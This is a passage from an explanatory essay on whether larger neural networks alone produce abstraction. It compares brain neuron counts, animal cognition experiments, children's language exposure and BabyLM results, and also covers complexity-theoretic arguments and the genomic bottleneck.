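- They are like fixed circuits, while intelligence needs something more like programs that operate on variables.
- They memorize where they ought to understand. GPT-3 could play chess, for example, but couldn't solve a small maze that somebody described to it in words.
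- They can't keep learning, because new training overwrites what they learned before (catastrophic forgetting).

One commenter on the post replied that all of these arguments would also imply that people aren't generally intelligent. A brain is also a network of neurons, so if neurons can implement language-like structures or run programs, the skeptic needs to name the difference that stops an artificial network from doing so. People forget things all the time. They can play chess but can't fold a protein, even when told the rules, and nobody concludes that they have only memorized chess. The commenter added that a language model can run a program by writing out its reasoning step by step.

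Skalse answered that the brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent, the procedure that shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. He agreed that an artificial network could in principle hold language-like structures, just as a network of simple logic gates can imitate a computer, but he doubted whether gradient descent would ever lead to them. He gave the example of convolutional networks, which scan an image by reusing one small set of connections everywhere. A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network can, but in practice training doesn't lead it to the same solution.

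I think the commenter has the better argument about what is possible, since any argument based on what neurons are made of or how they combine also applies to brains. Skalse's answer shifts the disagreement to what networks can learn. The convolutional network is a good example here because it shows that two networks can both be large enough for a solution while training finds it in only one. But it doesn't show that gradient descent misses language-like structures. Skalse said he didn't know how the brain is organized or which of its parts are innate, so he couldn't say what it has that gradient descent would fail to find.

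The examples are also dated. GPT-3's failure to solve a maze doesn't show that later models would fail. Even at the time, he considered the evidence mixed and did not think any of his ten arguments strongly refuted the case for scaling.

### A proof that learning is too hard

The arguments so far concern particular networks and training methods, but mathematicians can also ask how hard the learning problem is for any method. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes an early result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with just two hidden units and one output unit. They proved that deciding whether any setting of its parameters fits a given list of examples is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But this result concerns the worst case, and the examples people actually train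 on may be much easier.

A much more ambitious theorem comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a program that behaves like a person by learning from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. They make her task easy in almost every way:

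- She can collect as many examples as she has time for, with no errors or bias in them.
- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does the job exists, and it fits in the memory she has.
- She only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible, and her program only has to do slightly better than chance.

The last condition has an exact form. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and B_s the ones that a person might show in situation s. If the program A picks its behavior at random, it will be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program has to satisfy

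Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If half of all behaviors are suitable in every situation, chance gives 50 percent. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that is right 50.01 percent of the time would be good enough.

According to the theorem, no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. At n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

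The proof uses another problem that Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The task is to look at a stream of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is promised to be true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. One could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would beat chance exactly when some short program predicted every label, so her method would solve Hirahara's problem quickly. That problem has no fast solution, so she can't have such a method.

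Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems produced in the near future will be "decoys" that look human in casual tests but are wrong in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to individual abilities such as reasoning, perception and analogy. More memory doesn't help, because the required resources grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

If this were right, it would rule out much more than scaling, because the theorem covers every learning method. An engineer who built in variables from the start would fail too. The theorem therefore can't support Marcus or anyone else who thinks a better design would succeed where a larger network fails.

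### Real data are not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof's weak point is its definition of data. In the informal version, the examples come from human behavior, but the proof requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work on examples from any source, provided that a computer can generate them quickly. Hirahara's problem fits only this broader definition, because its examples have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behavior might therefore fail on them without any contradiction.

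The mathematics of the proof stays the same if "human behavior" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The proof would then show that no tractable method can learn to label those photographs, which networks have done since 2012. Guerzhoy adds that one could equally "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

The theorem does establish that no fast method learns everything. That is much less surprising, and computer scientists had known similar results since the 1980s. Some data is hopeless to learn from, such as the output of cryptographic functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Human behavior, by contrast, has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for instance, make only legal moves. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure can succeed on human data and still fail on scrambled data, just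 as convolutional networks do well on natural images because their layout suits them.

Guerzhoy doubts that the theorem can be defended by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble their input. According to this defense, human data would include the results of such algorithms, and a learner would have no hope of predicting them. But people have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper, and the learner's task may become much easier if the data include the written steps. It is also unclear whether people can carry out every algorithm or only a limited number of known ones and their close relatives.

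Language models give a further reason to doubt that the theorem applies to human data. Its standard for success is only slightly better than chance, and these models predict the next word of human writing far better than that, in passages thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in trivially simple situations, but long passages of ordinary prose don't qualify. Text is only one part of human behavior, and a model that predicts it well on average can still fail on unusual cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behavior is tractable. It may still turn out to be intractable, but showing this would require an exact mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has.

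## Brains of different sizes as a natural experiment

If larger networks are better at abstraction, animals with more neurons should be too. Brains range from under a million neurons in a honeybee to about 257 billion in an African elephant, so comparing species provides a rough natural experiment on size. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* presents the popular version of the argument, that an animal's intelligence tracks the number of neurons in its cortex and that AI systems also get better with more parameters. The essay suggests this may be because a brain with too few neurons has to store several concepts in the same ones, which makes each concept harder to use.

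In a proper experiment, the animals would differ only in brain size. Real species also differ in how their brains are wired, how they live and what they learn while growing up.

### Counting neurons

Biologists long compared brains mostly by weight. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster way to count brain cells. The method essentially turns preserved brain tissue into soup, as Herculano-Houzel explained in MIRI's *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*. Detergent dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. The researchers shake the soup until it is uniform and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes how staining a protein found in nearly all neurons then shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

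Weight turned out to be a poor guide. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared the capuchin monkey with the capybara, a giant rodent. The capybara's brain is heavier, but the capuchin's has more than twice as many neurons. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so brain weight grows roughly in proportion to

N^1.55

where N is the number of neurons. In primates the exponent is about 1.06. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate's only about 11 times.

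| Brain | Weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Prediction for a rodent brain of human weight | 1,500 g | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Prediction for a primate brain of human weight | 1,500 g | 93 billion | 25 billion |

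The elephant figures come from one adult male, examined in *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). It had three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, the elephant would far surpass people. After the count, she and her colleagues favored the cortex alone, where people have about three times as many neurons as the elephant. The new measure may well be right, but they chose it after the elephant had ruled out the old one, so the elephant is weak evidence for it.

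The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is a harder case. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, more than twice Herculano-Houzel's figure for people. The researchers counted cells in thin slices rather than in dissolved tissue. Some slice counts for people are also higher than hers, at 21 to 26 billion, but still well below the whale's. Nobody knows how well pilot whales reason.

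The human count is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) points out that the figure of 86 billion is based on the brains of four men, and that the true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. None of the nine people had cognitive impairment, although their counts ranged from 62 to 95 billion.

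### Is the human brain just a larger primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" because it has 86 billion neurons, only about 7 percent fewer than predicted for a primate brain of that weight. If nothing else had changed, evolution would have produced human abstraction by enlarging an existing design. That would be a biological precedent for the sufficiency claim.

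The rule fits the cortex much less well. It predicts 25 billion neurons there, but people have 16 billion, about a third fewer. The claim also concerns only the number of cells. Herculano-Houzel accepts that people may also benefit from changes in the relative size of particular brain areas or in the wiring of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. She thinks such changes work together with the large number of neurons.

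Some genetic evidence suggests that evolution mainly made brains larger, and some suggests that it also changed their connections. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that monkeys, apes and people gained neurons as copies of one short stretch of DNA multiplied in their genomes, a change that would mainly add size. But when researchers put SRGAP2C, a gene that only humans have, into mice, neurons in the cortex received more connections from other cortical neurons, and the mice got better at learning to tell stimuli apart.

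Human and mouse neurons also differ in shape, and *Of mice and men* traces a difference between the two species' networks to the structure of the neurons' branches, or dendrites. But monkeys may share the human structure, so a comparison with mice can't show that human brains differ from the usual primate pattern.

People also take much longer than monkeys to grow up. The cognitive scientist Jessica Cantlon told Nautilus that a one-year-old monkey does as well as a three-year-old child on a number task such as picking the cup with more food. In an artificial network, a longer period of learning would count as a change in training, not in size.

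Cantlon nevertheless thinks quantity explains most of the difference between people and other primates. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that even the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought was special in people, seems to be largely an enlarged version of the chimpanzee's. They also see no genetic evidence for new circuits devoted to language or relational reasoning. This is a good argument against a single special-purpose module, but a gene like SRGAP2C, which alters connections in the cortex generally, could still matter a lot.

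### Same or different

To find out whether more neurons bring more abstraction, researchers also have to test the animals. In a common test, an animal learns to choose things that are the same, or things that are different, and then has to do so with things it never encountered in training. This resembles the infants' test with new syllables.

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews experiments in which bees flew into a Y-shaped maze. A bee passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disk, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. Only the matching arm held sugar water. After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colors with black-and-white gratings, which the bee had never seen in the maze. Bees chose the matching grating, and other bees transferred the rule from odors to colors. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural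 network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that bees were right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bees could also learn the opposite rule and choose whatever differed from the sample.

Critics suggested that the bees were just following their habit of staying with one kind of flower. Giurfa answers that this habit depends on reward, and the bees never got any at the sample. The habit also can't explain how bees learned to choose the option that differed from the sample. He concedes that the bees were experienced foragers and may have brought useful knowledge, though their first choices in training were random.

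Cope and colleagues built a small artificial network, modeled on the bee's brain, that passes the same tests. Certain cells in the bee's brain respond up to 50 percent less to a stimulus the bee has just encountered. In the model, another group of cells has a high threshold and becomes active only when this response is at full strength, which happens when the stimulus is new. Training only has to determine whether this novelty signal makes the bee more or less likely to enter an arm. The signal doesn't depend on what the stimulus is, so the learned rule works for gratings as well as colors.

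This takes very few neurons, but it is a modest kind of abstraction. A novelty detector couldn't distinguish ABA ("ga ti ga") from ABB ("ga ti ti"), because the last syllable of each repeats a recent one.

Newly hatched ducklings may manage the task without any reward. They imprint on a moving object they see soon after hatching, normally their mother, and then follow it. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) showed each duckling a pair of moving objects, such as two spheres, and later let it follow either of two new pairs, such as two pyramids or a cube with a cuboid. The pair with the familiar relation was followed by 32 of 47 ducklings when the objects varied in shape and 45 of 66 when they varied in color (Life Lines, *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different*, 2016). Both are 68 percent, a little below the "about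 three-quarters" in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Bird-brained?* (2016).

Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, objected that a more robust statistical analysis calls the conclusion into question, while Martinho and Kacelnik stood by their analysis. If the result holds, a brain can learn this relation with almost no experience, and the duckling's inherited inductive bias would explain most of that ability.

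### Matching one relation to another

*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* reports that preschool children asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?" often answer "duckling", matching the object instead of the relation. Relational matching-to-sample poses this kind of problem without words. If the sample is two circles, the animal should choose two squares over a triangle with a star. If the sample is a circle with a cross, it should choose the triangle with the star. None of the shapes in the sample appears among the choices, so the animal can't succeed by matching shapes.

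In 1997 Roger Thompson and colleagues gave this test to five chimpanzees. The four that had previously learned to use symbols passed, and the fifth failed. Similarly, Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children under four succeed only when they get words for the relations. The symbols didn't add neurons. They probably helped because a single symbol can stand for a whole relation, which leaves less to keep in mind when comparing two relations.

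Animals can also pass the test without symbols, but it may take a lot of training. Fagot and Thompson reported in 2011 that 6 of 29 baboons learned the task, after many thousands of trials. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) reports the first evidence of the ability in a monkey from the Americas, based on tests of five capuchins. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues taught two hooded crows to match items by color, shape and number, then gave them pairs that they could match only by relation. The crows were right more than three-quarters of the time without any training on relations.

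A crow has far fewer neurons than a baboon, yet both crows passed and 23 of the 29 baboons failed. This doesn't show that crows are better at abstraction, because only two were tested and their training was different, but neuron counts would not have predicted the result. As evidence that size helps, Cantlon and Piantadosi note that apes learn such tasks more readily than crows and their relatives do.

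An animal could also pass the test without representing sameness. Two squares look more uniform than a triangle with a star, and so do two circles, so an animal that chose the pair closest to the sample in variety would always be right. The bumblebee paper raises this objection to matching tests in general, and also criticizes the amount of training they require.

### Do species with larger brains score higher?

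In the best-known large comparison of species, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, neither of which tested abstraction. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tasks. In one, the animal saw food inside a transparent tube and had to reach around to the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. In the other, it had to stop searching in the usual place after watching the food move elsewhere. Of the measures the researchers tried, absolute brain volume best predicted success.

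Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalyzed these results. Among monkeys and apes, species with larger brains did better (p < 0.01, meaning a link this strong would appear less than 1 percent of the time if none existed). Among other mammals, they found no sign of a link (p = 0.71). They also examined five tasks from another study that researchers had treated as tests of inhibition. Scores on the tasks fell into two groups, which suggests that the tasks measure at least two abilities.

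Monkeys and apes differ in more than brain size. Dunbar and Shultz argue that self-control helps primates hold stable groups together, for example by waiting while others rest. Large brains, group living and good scores may therefore occur together, which makes it hard to tell which causes which. MacLean's team, by contrast, had not found group size to be a strong predictor of scores. Motivation can also affect scores, since a very hungry animal may grab at the food even if it knows the way around.

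Body size is another problem. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron numbers evolve together with body mass in birds and mammals, so a species may have many neurons simply because it is big. They made the point in a dispute about *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which Herculano-Houzel had compared to primates based on its estimated neuron count.

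Birds further weaken the link between brain size and performance. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do about as well as great apes on the tube task. Neuron counts partly explain this, because songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to *Bird brains*. But an ape's brain is so much heavier than a raven's that the ape still has far more neurons.

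The closest thing to a controlled experiment comes from guppies. Researchers bred lines that differ by more than 15 percent in brain mass relative to body size, and the larger-brained fish did better on several cognitive tests. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) reports that the larger-brained fish also have more neurons. Because the researchers selected for brain size, this is better evidence that it affects cognition than any comparison between species. The link doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Caspar and colleagues found no such link in the evidence from mice and only a moderate one in people.

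### Threefold more neurons, and language

By Herculano-Houzel's estimates, a chimpanzee's cortex has roughly six billion neurons, and a person's has less than three times as many. GPT-3, by comparison, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. If size alone explains the difference between people and chimpanzees, then a small increase in size can have a large effect.

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people can store more information than other animals and pass it between mental systems faster, and that a gradual gain of this sort can suddenly make a new ability possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognize only if it can remember at least four items. Room for one more item would therefore let an animal that can remember only three find the pattern. In an experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees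 and capuchins learned solutions with one or two stages by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solution.

They also use apes to argue that culture isn't enough to produce human abilities. Even when apes get more direct social input, they don't acquire the abilities of a human child. Something about the ape's brain must limit what it can learn, though the cause could be its wiring as easily as its size.

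A human-sized brain isn't enough either. Some deaf people in Nicaragua grew up without a conventional language and invented their own gestures, which include no systematic way to count. They have difficulty with numbers, as do the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose counting words amount to "one, two, many". Nothing suggests that either group has fewer neurons than other people. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more generally that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. Human brains haven't grown since people invented algebra, but a teenager can now learn in a few years what took mathematicians many centuries to work out.

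Language and culture arrived along with the extra neurons, and the two changes probably made each other more useful. Comparing people with chimpanzees therefore has the same flaw as comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, because in both cases size and learning material changed together.

Comparisons among animals without language avoid that problem, and they give some support to the idea that brain size matters. Monkeys and apes have brains built on much the same plan, and those with larger brains tend to score higher, though mostly on tests of self-control. The guppy results suggest that size is part of the cause. So we can reasonably expect some benefit from enlarging a network while keeping its design. But the chimpanzees that passed relational matching had learned symbols, which a larger brain would not have given them. And a honeybee, with under a million neurons, can apply "same" and "different"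 to new stimuli, so an artificial network with billions of parameters that can't do this must lack something other than size.

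## How much data people and models need

The honeybees in Giurfa's maze learned to match colors in 60 trials, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a large language model is trained on. Skeptics see this difference as the main empirical sign that current networks lack some of the brain's inductive biases.

They reason that examples help a learner by ruling out wrong solutions. A learner that considers only two rules, copying the first syllable or copying the second, can decide between them from the single string "ga ti ga". A learner that would accept any lookup table needs at least one string for each opening syllable. Needing a lot of data therefore suggests that a learner's biases suit its task badly, although the learner may just have more to learn.

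### Words heard and tokens read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated how much language people take in. Children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. By age five, they have heard between 6 and 60 million words. By age 20, the total is between 30 and 400 million, and the upper figure includes reading two or three books a week for years.

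Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. According to Frank, GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, on 33 trillion.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per word heard by a five-year-old | Tokens per word heard or read by a 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
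| GPT-3 | 0.5 trillion | 8,300 to 83,000 | 1,250 to 17,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 550,000 to 5.5 million | 83,000 to 1.1 million |

DeepSeek's model had about a million times as much language as a five-year-old, and 100,000 to a million times as much as a 20-year-old. These ratios are slightly too high, because a word often takes more than one token. The gap is 66 times as wide as it was for GPT-3. Newer networks also learn much more, so the wider gap doesn't mean they learn more slowly.

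### What the count leaves out

DeepSeek tested its model on graduate-level science, programming and general knowledge in two languages, none of which a five-year-old has mastered. Nobody knows how much of the 33 trillion tokens went into learning facts and how much into learning to abstract. Frank points out that the tests also differ, because psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while models often get difficult reasoning problems. He still expects a gap after fairer testing, because adults have encountered far less language than models and pass most of the same tests. Even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

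Besides hearing words, children see and touch things, act and watch what happens, and talk with adults who respond to them. But most of this experience comes without labels. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labeled examples. A child who asked one question every waking second would need most of a year to get that many.

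The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that the senses explain the gap. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he argues that the amount of sensory data matters little because most of it is predictable. An image is equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Blind and deaf people often reason as well as anyone else, and adding images to a language model's training hasn't greatly reduced its need for data. He is also not convinced that children learn quickly because they choose what to learn, and gives the example of the weeks he spent as a boy running Mario into the first pit of a video game because he liked the sound.

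The evidence from blind people is the most persuasive of these points, since they lack the largest stream of sensory data. But they still touch things, act and hold conversations, so this evidence doesn't rule out interaction as an explanation.

### Language models on a child's budget

BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants may choose their own training text, but it can contain at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or 10 million in a smaller track. Because the amount is fixed, differences in their results have to come from the choice of text, the design of the network or the way it trains.

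The third round also limited repetition, usually to ten passes over the text, because more passes had raised scores the year before and favored teams with more computing power. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) covers the round's 32 models. The tests included choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, and forming the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed".

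New designs and training objectives helped most. Many teams tried a curriculum that leads from easy text to hard, but the best entries relied on other changes. In the two text-only tracks, extra training computation had no strong link with better scores. The average scores on the language tasks show how much design can matter:

| Network | Score after 10 million words | Score after 100 million words |
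|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with ordinary next-word training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version for each amount | 57.3 | 63.0 |

GPT-BERT, the winner of the previous round, learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Trained on 10 million words, it beat a GPT-2 model that had about four times as many parameters and was trained on ten times as much text. The organizers deliberately kept GPT-2's training simple, so careful tuning may explain part of the difference. In the 10-million-word track, the 2025 winner scored 58.3, slightly better than GPT-BERT, by concentrating on the hidden words that were hardest for the network to predict.

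On the grammar test, some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A small network can therefore learn much of English grammar from a human amount of text. The invented verbs are a better test of abstraction, because a network can't have memorized their past tenses. Performance on them stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the networks may have moved from memorizing to generalizing at that point, but haven't tested this.

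The entries were much worse at learning a new task from a few examples in their input, called in-context learning. According to earlier work that Charpentier and colleagues cite, this ability depends on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. Induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the BabyLM limit. By Frank's monthly rates, a seven-month-old has heard at most 7 million words, yet infants of that age passed Marcus's test with new syllables. The infants only had to notice a broken pattern, which is easier than completing one. Still, the facts a language model learns from the same text can't easily explain why it needs over 350 times as much data, since the comparison concerns an early ability to use patterns.

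Images and feedback have not closed the gap so far. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no entry trained with images beat the organizers' own models in 2025, and no entry that learned from a teacher model beat the best text-only ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that children benefit from sight and conversation, because only one team entered the image track and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for moving around a house.

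### What individual children hear

BabyLM's text includes subtitles, children's books and encyclopedia articles. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on speech from children's own homes, transcribed from videos that 20 families recorded from the child's point of view. The transcripts total about 2.8 million tokens. The experiment varied the text and the number of parameters separately, so it can distinguish their effects.

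More text clearly helped with grammar. On a test where guessing scores 50 percent, a GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters averaged 55 percent when it trained on one family's speech and scored 67 percent when it trained on all 20 families' speech. More parameters helped only when there was enough text. With all 2.8 million tokens, a version with 39 million parameters scored 63 percent, four points below the larger network. With about 730,000 tokens, the smaller network did roughly as well as the larger one or slightly better.

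Neither change improved scores much on a test of abstraction in which an invented word names a member of a familiar category. The network should infer that the new thing has the category's properties, but every network trained on the families' speech scored about 50 percent. These networks trained on much less language than a typical five-year-old has heard, so the result shows only that this amount wasn't enough for them.

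*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) looks at data diversity in the same kind of material. With the total amount of text held constant, mixing speech from more children had a clearer benefit for predicting new speech than for grammar. Models also predicted speech best when it came from the home they had trained on. How well one child's model predicted another child's speech varied from pair to pair, and a program that only counts five-word sequences reproduced much of that variation. The models' advantage on familiar homes therefore seems to come largely from familiar wording.

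### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

If brains owe their data efficiency to inherited biases, the genome must carry those biases. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that learning can't explain how quickly animals become competent. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Young deer mice build burrows typical of their own species, even when foster mothers of another species raise them.

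However, the genome has no room for a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare the two quantities:

- A table of all possible connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold up to 200 million.
- The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵.

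They put the human shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts it at six or more. The genome must therefore carry compact rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors", that apply to many neurons at once. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. As in the syllable example, the choice is between a rule and a table, but here the table is too big to store. He suggests the limit may be useful because it forces evolution to keep what is general and drop the details.

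Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two networks. A large one with about 600,000 connections learned to recognize handwritten digits. A small one, the "genome", had only about 2,000 parameters and learned to produce the strength of each connection in the large network from labels on the two units it joined. The researchers then trained the large network further, starting from the strengths the small one produced, and repeated the cycle. Eventually, the small network could generate a large one that recognized 94 percent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for a network with random connections and 98 percent after full training.

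This shows that a very small genome can encode a skill. The results for learning were less encouraging. On photographs of animals and vehicles, networks that started this way began ahead of other networks but improved no faster. A genome specialized in digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. The only benefit for a new task came when the researchers moved from photographs to house numbers and passed on just the early layers. Those layers helped more after compression than when copied directly.

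In 2026, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* applied the idea to recurrent networks. The resulting networks had fewer parameters to learn and were less affected by noise. Neither experiment has produced a network that learns unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as an animal does.

### Was evolution a form of pretraining?

Hasson and colleagues replied to arguments from innate structure that evolution is itself a fitting process. On this view, a newborn is like a language model after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A child's few million words would then correspond to the small amount of extra training that adapts a pretrained model to a new use, and comparing those words with 33 trillion tokens would leave out most of the data that shaped the child.

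The genome's small capacity, known as the genomic bottleneck, limits the comparison between evolution and pretraining. Pretraining passes on every parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, and even at four bits each they take up about 1,000 times as much space as the human genome. Evolution can't have passed on anything so detailed. It could pass on a layout, rules for changing connections and goals for learning, which in an artificial network are mostly the developers' work. So evolution is more like a long search for a good design and training method than like pretraining.

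If the brain has an ingredient that networks lack, it must be fairly small, because the genome holds only about 125 megabytes and also encodes the rest of the body. That is encouraging for anyone looking for the ingredient, but also a reason to doubt that enlarging a network would supply it, since the brain inherits a compact set of instructions and enlarging a network doesn't change the network's instructions.

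### What might be missing

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize worse than people. This was a change of emphasis for Sutskever, who had once thought that good networks were only a matter of data and training. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do.

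Sutskever's main reason was that models did extremely well on standard tests but disappointed in practical work. He suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning or the choice of training data. If developers pick training problems that resemble the tests, a high score is little help in predicting how a model will do on very different problems. Sutskever said that something important was missing but wouldn't disclose his ideas about it. He was describing the models of a year ago, and his company depends on finding new methods, so his opinion needs support from experiments.

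Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organization Convergent Research, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers may have neglected the loss function. A language model's loss function gives it one simple objective, predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many objectives, for different regions and stages of growth, which together act as a curriculum. Such objectives could fit into the genome's limited space much more easily than a wiring diagram of the brain could.

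He draws on a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes to explain how an inborn objective could apply to things our ancestors never encountered. Older parts of the brain make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles toward them. Other regions learn to predict the flinch from what the cortex has learned about the world. If the cortex has a concept of spiders, the word "spider" can then trigger the same reaction.

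This would explain how people come to care about the right things early in life. It explains abstraction less well, because the alarm spreads from the insect to the word only if the cortex already represents what they have in common. Marblestone attributes that representation to the cortex's powerful general learning. He also thinks the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model natively predicts only what comes next.

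Gwern's hypothesis allows size a larger role. Relative to the amount of language they receive, brains have far more adjustable connections than language models do. A five-year-old has at least 10¹⁴ synapses and has heard at most 60 million words, which comes to more than a million synapses per word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one parameter for every 20 training tokens. Many synapses have nothing to do with language, but the difference is still vast.

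Gwern proposes training very large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets with a high learning rate, so that each update changes the parameters a lot. These changes would keep pushing the network out of solutions that rely on memorized details, until it reached one that works more generally. The network would perform poorly for most of its training and remember few facts. To test this, he suggests training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, then evaluating them on arithmetic and on images altered to fool networks.

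He rates his own hypothesis "unlikely". Even if it's correct, it doesn't support the sufficiency claim, because the extra parameters would help only with a different way of training.

### Biases that come from data

Networks may be able to learn the biases they lack. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but afterward a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. On this view, the trillions of tokens go toward learning good biases, and a fair comparison with people would count only the examples needed for the next task. Gwern notes that networks look about as data-efficient as people or animals in many narrow comparisons of this kind. Induction heads are a clear case of a learned bias, since they develop during training on ordinary text without anyone building them in.

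Training across many small tasks can do the same on purpose, as in the meta-learning experiments that Griffiths and colleagues describe. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tries a related method for BabyLM, training a network first on structured data that isn't natural language. Its competition model trained on an equal mix of the three best kinds of such data, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese.

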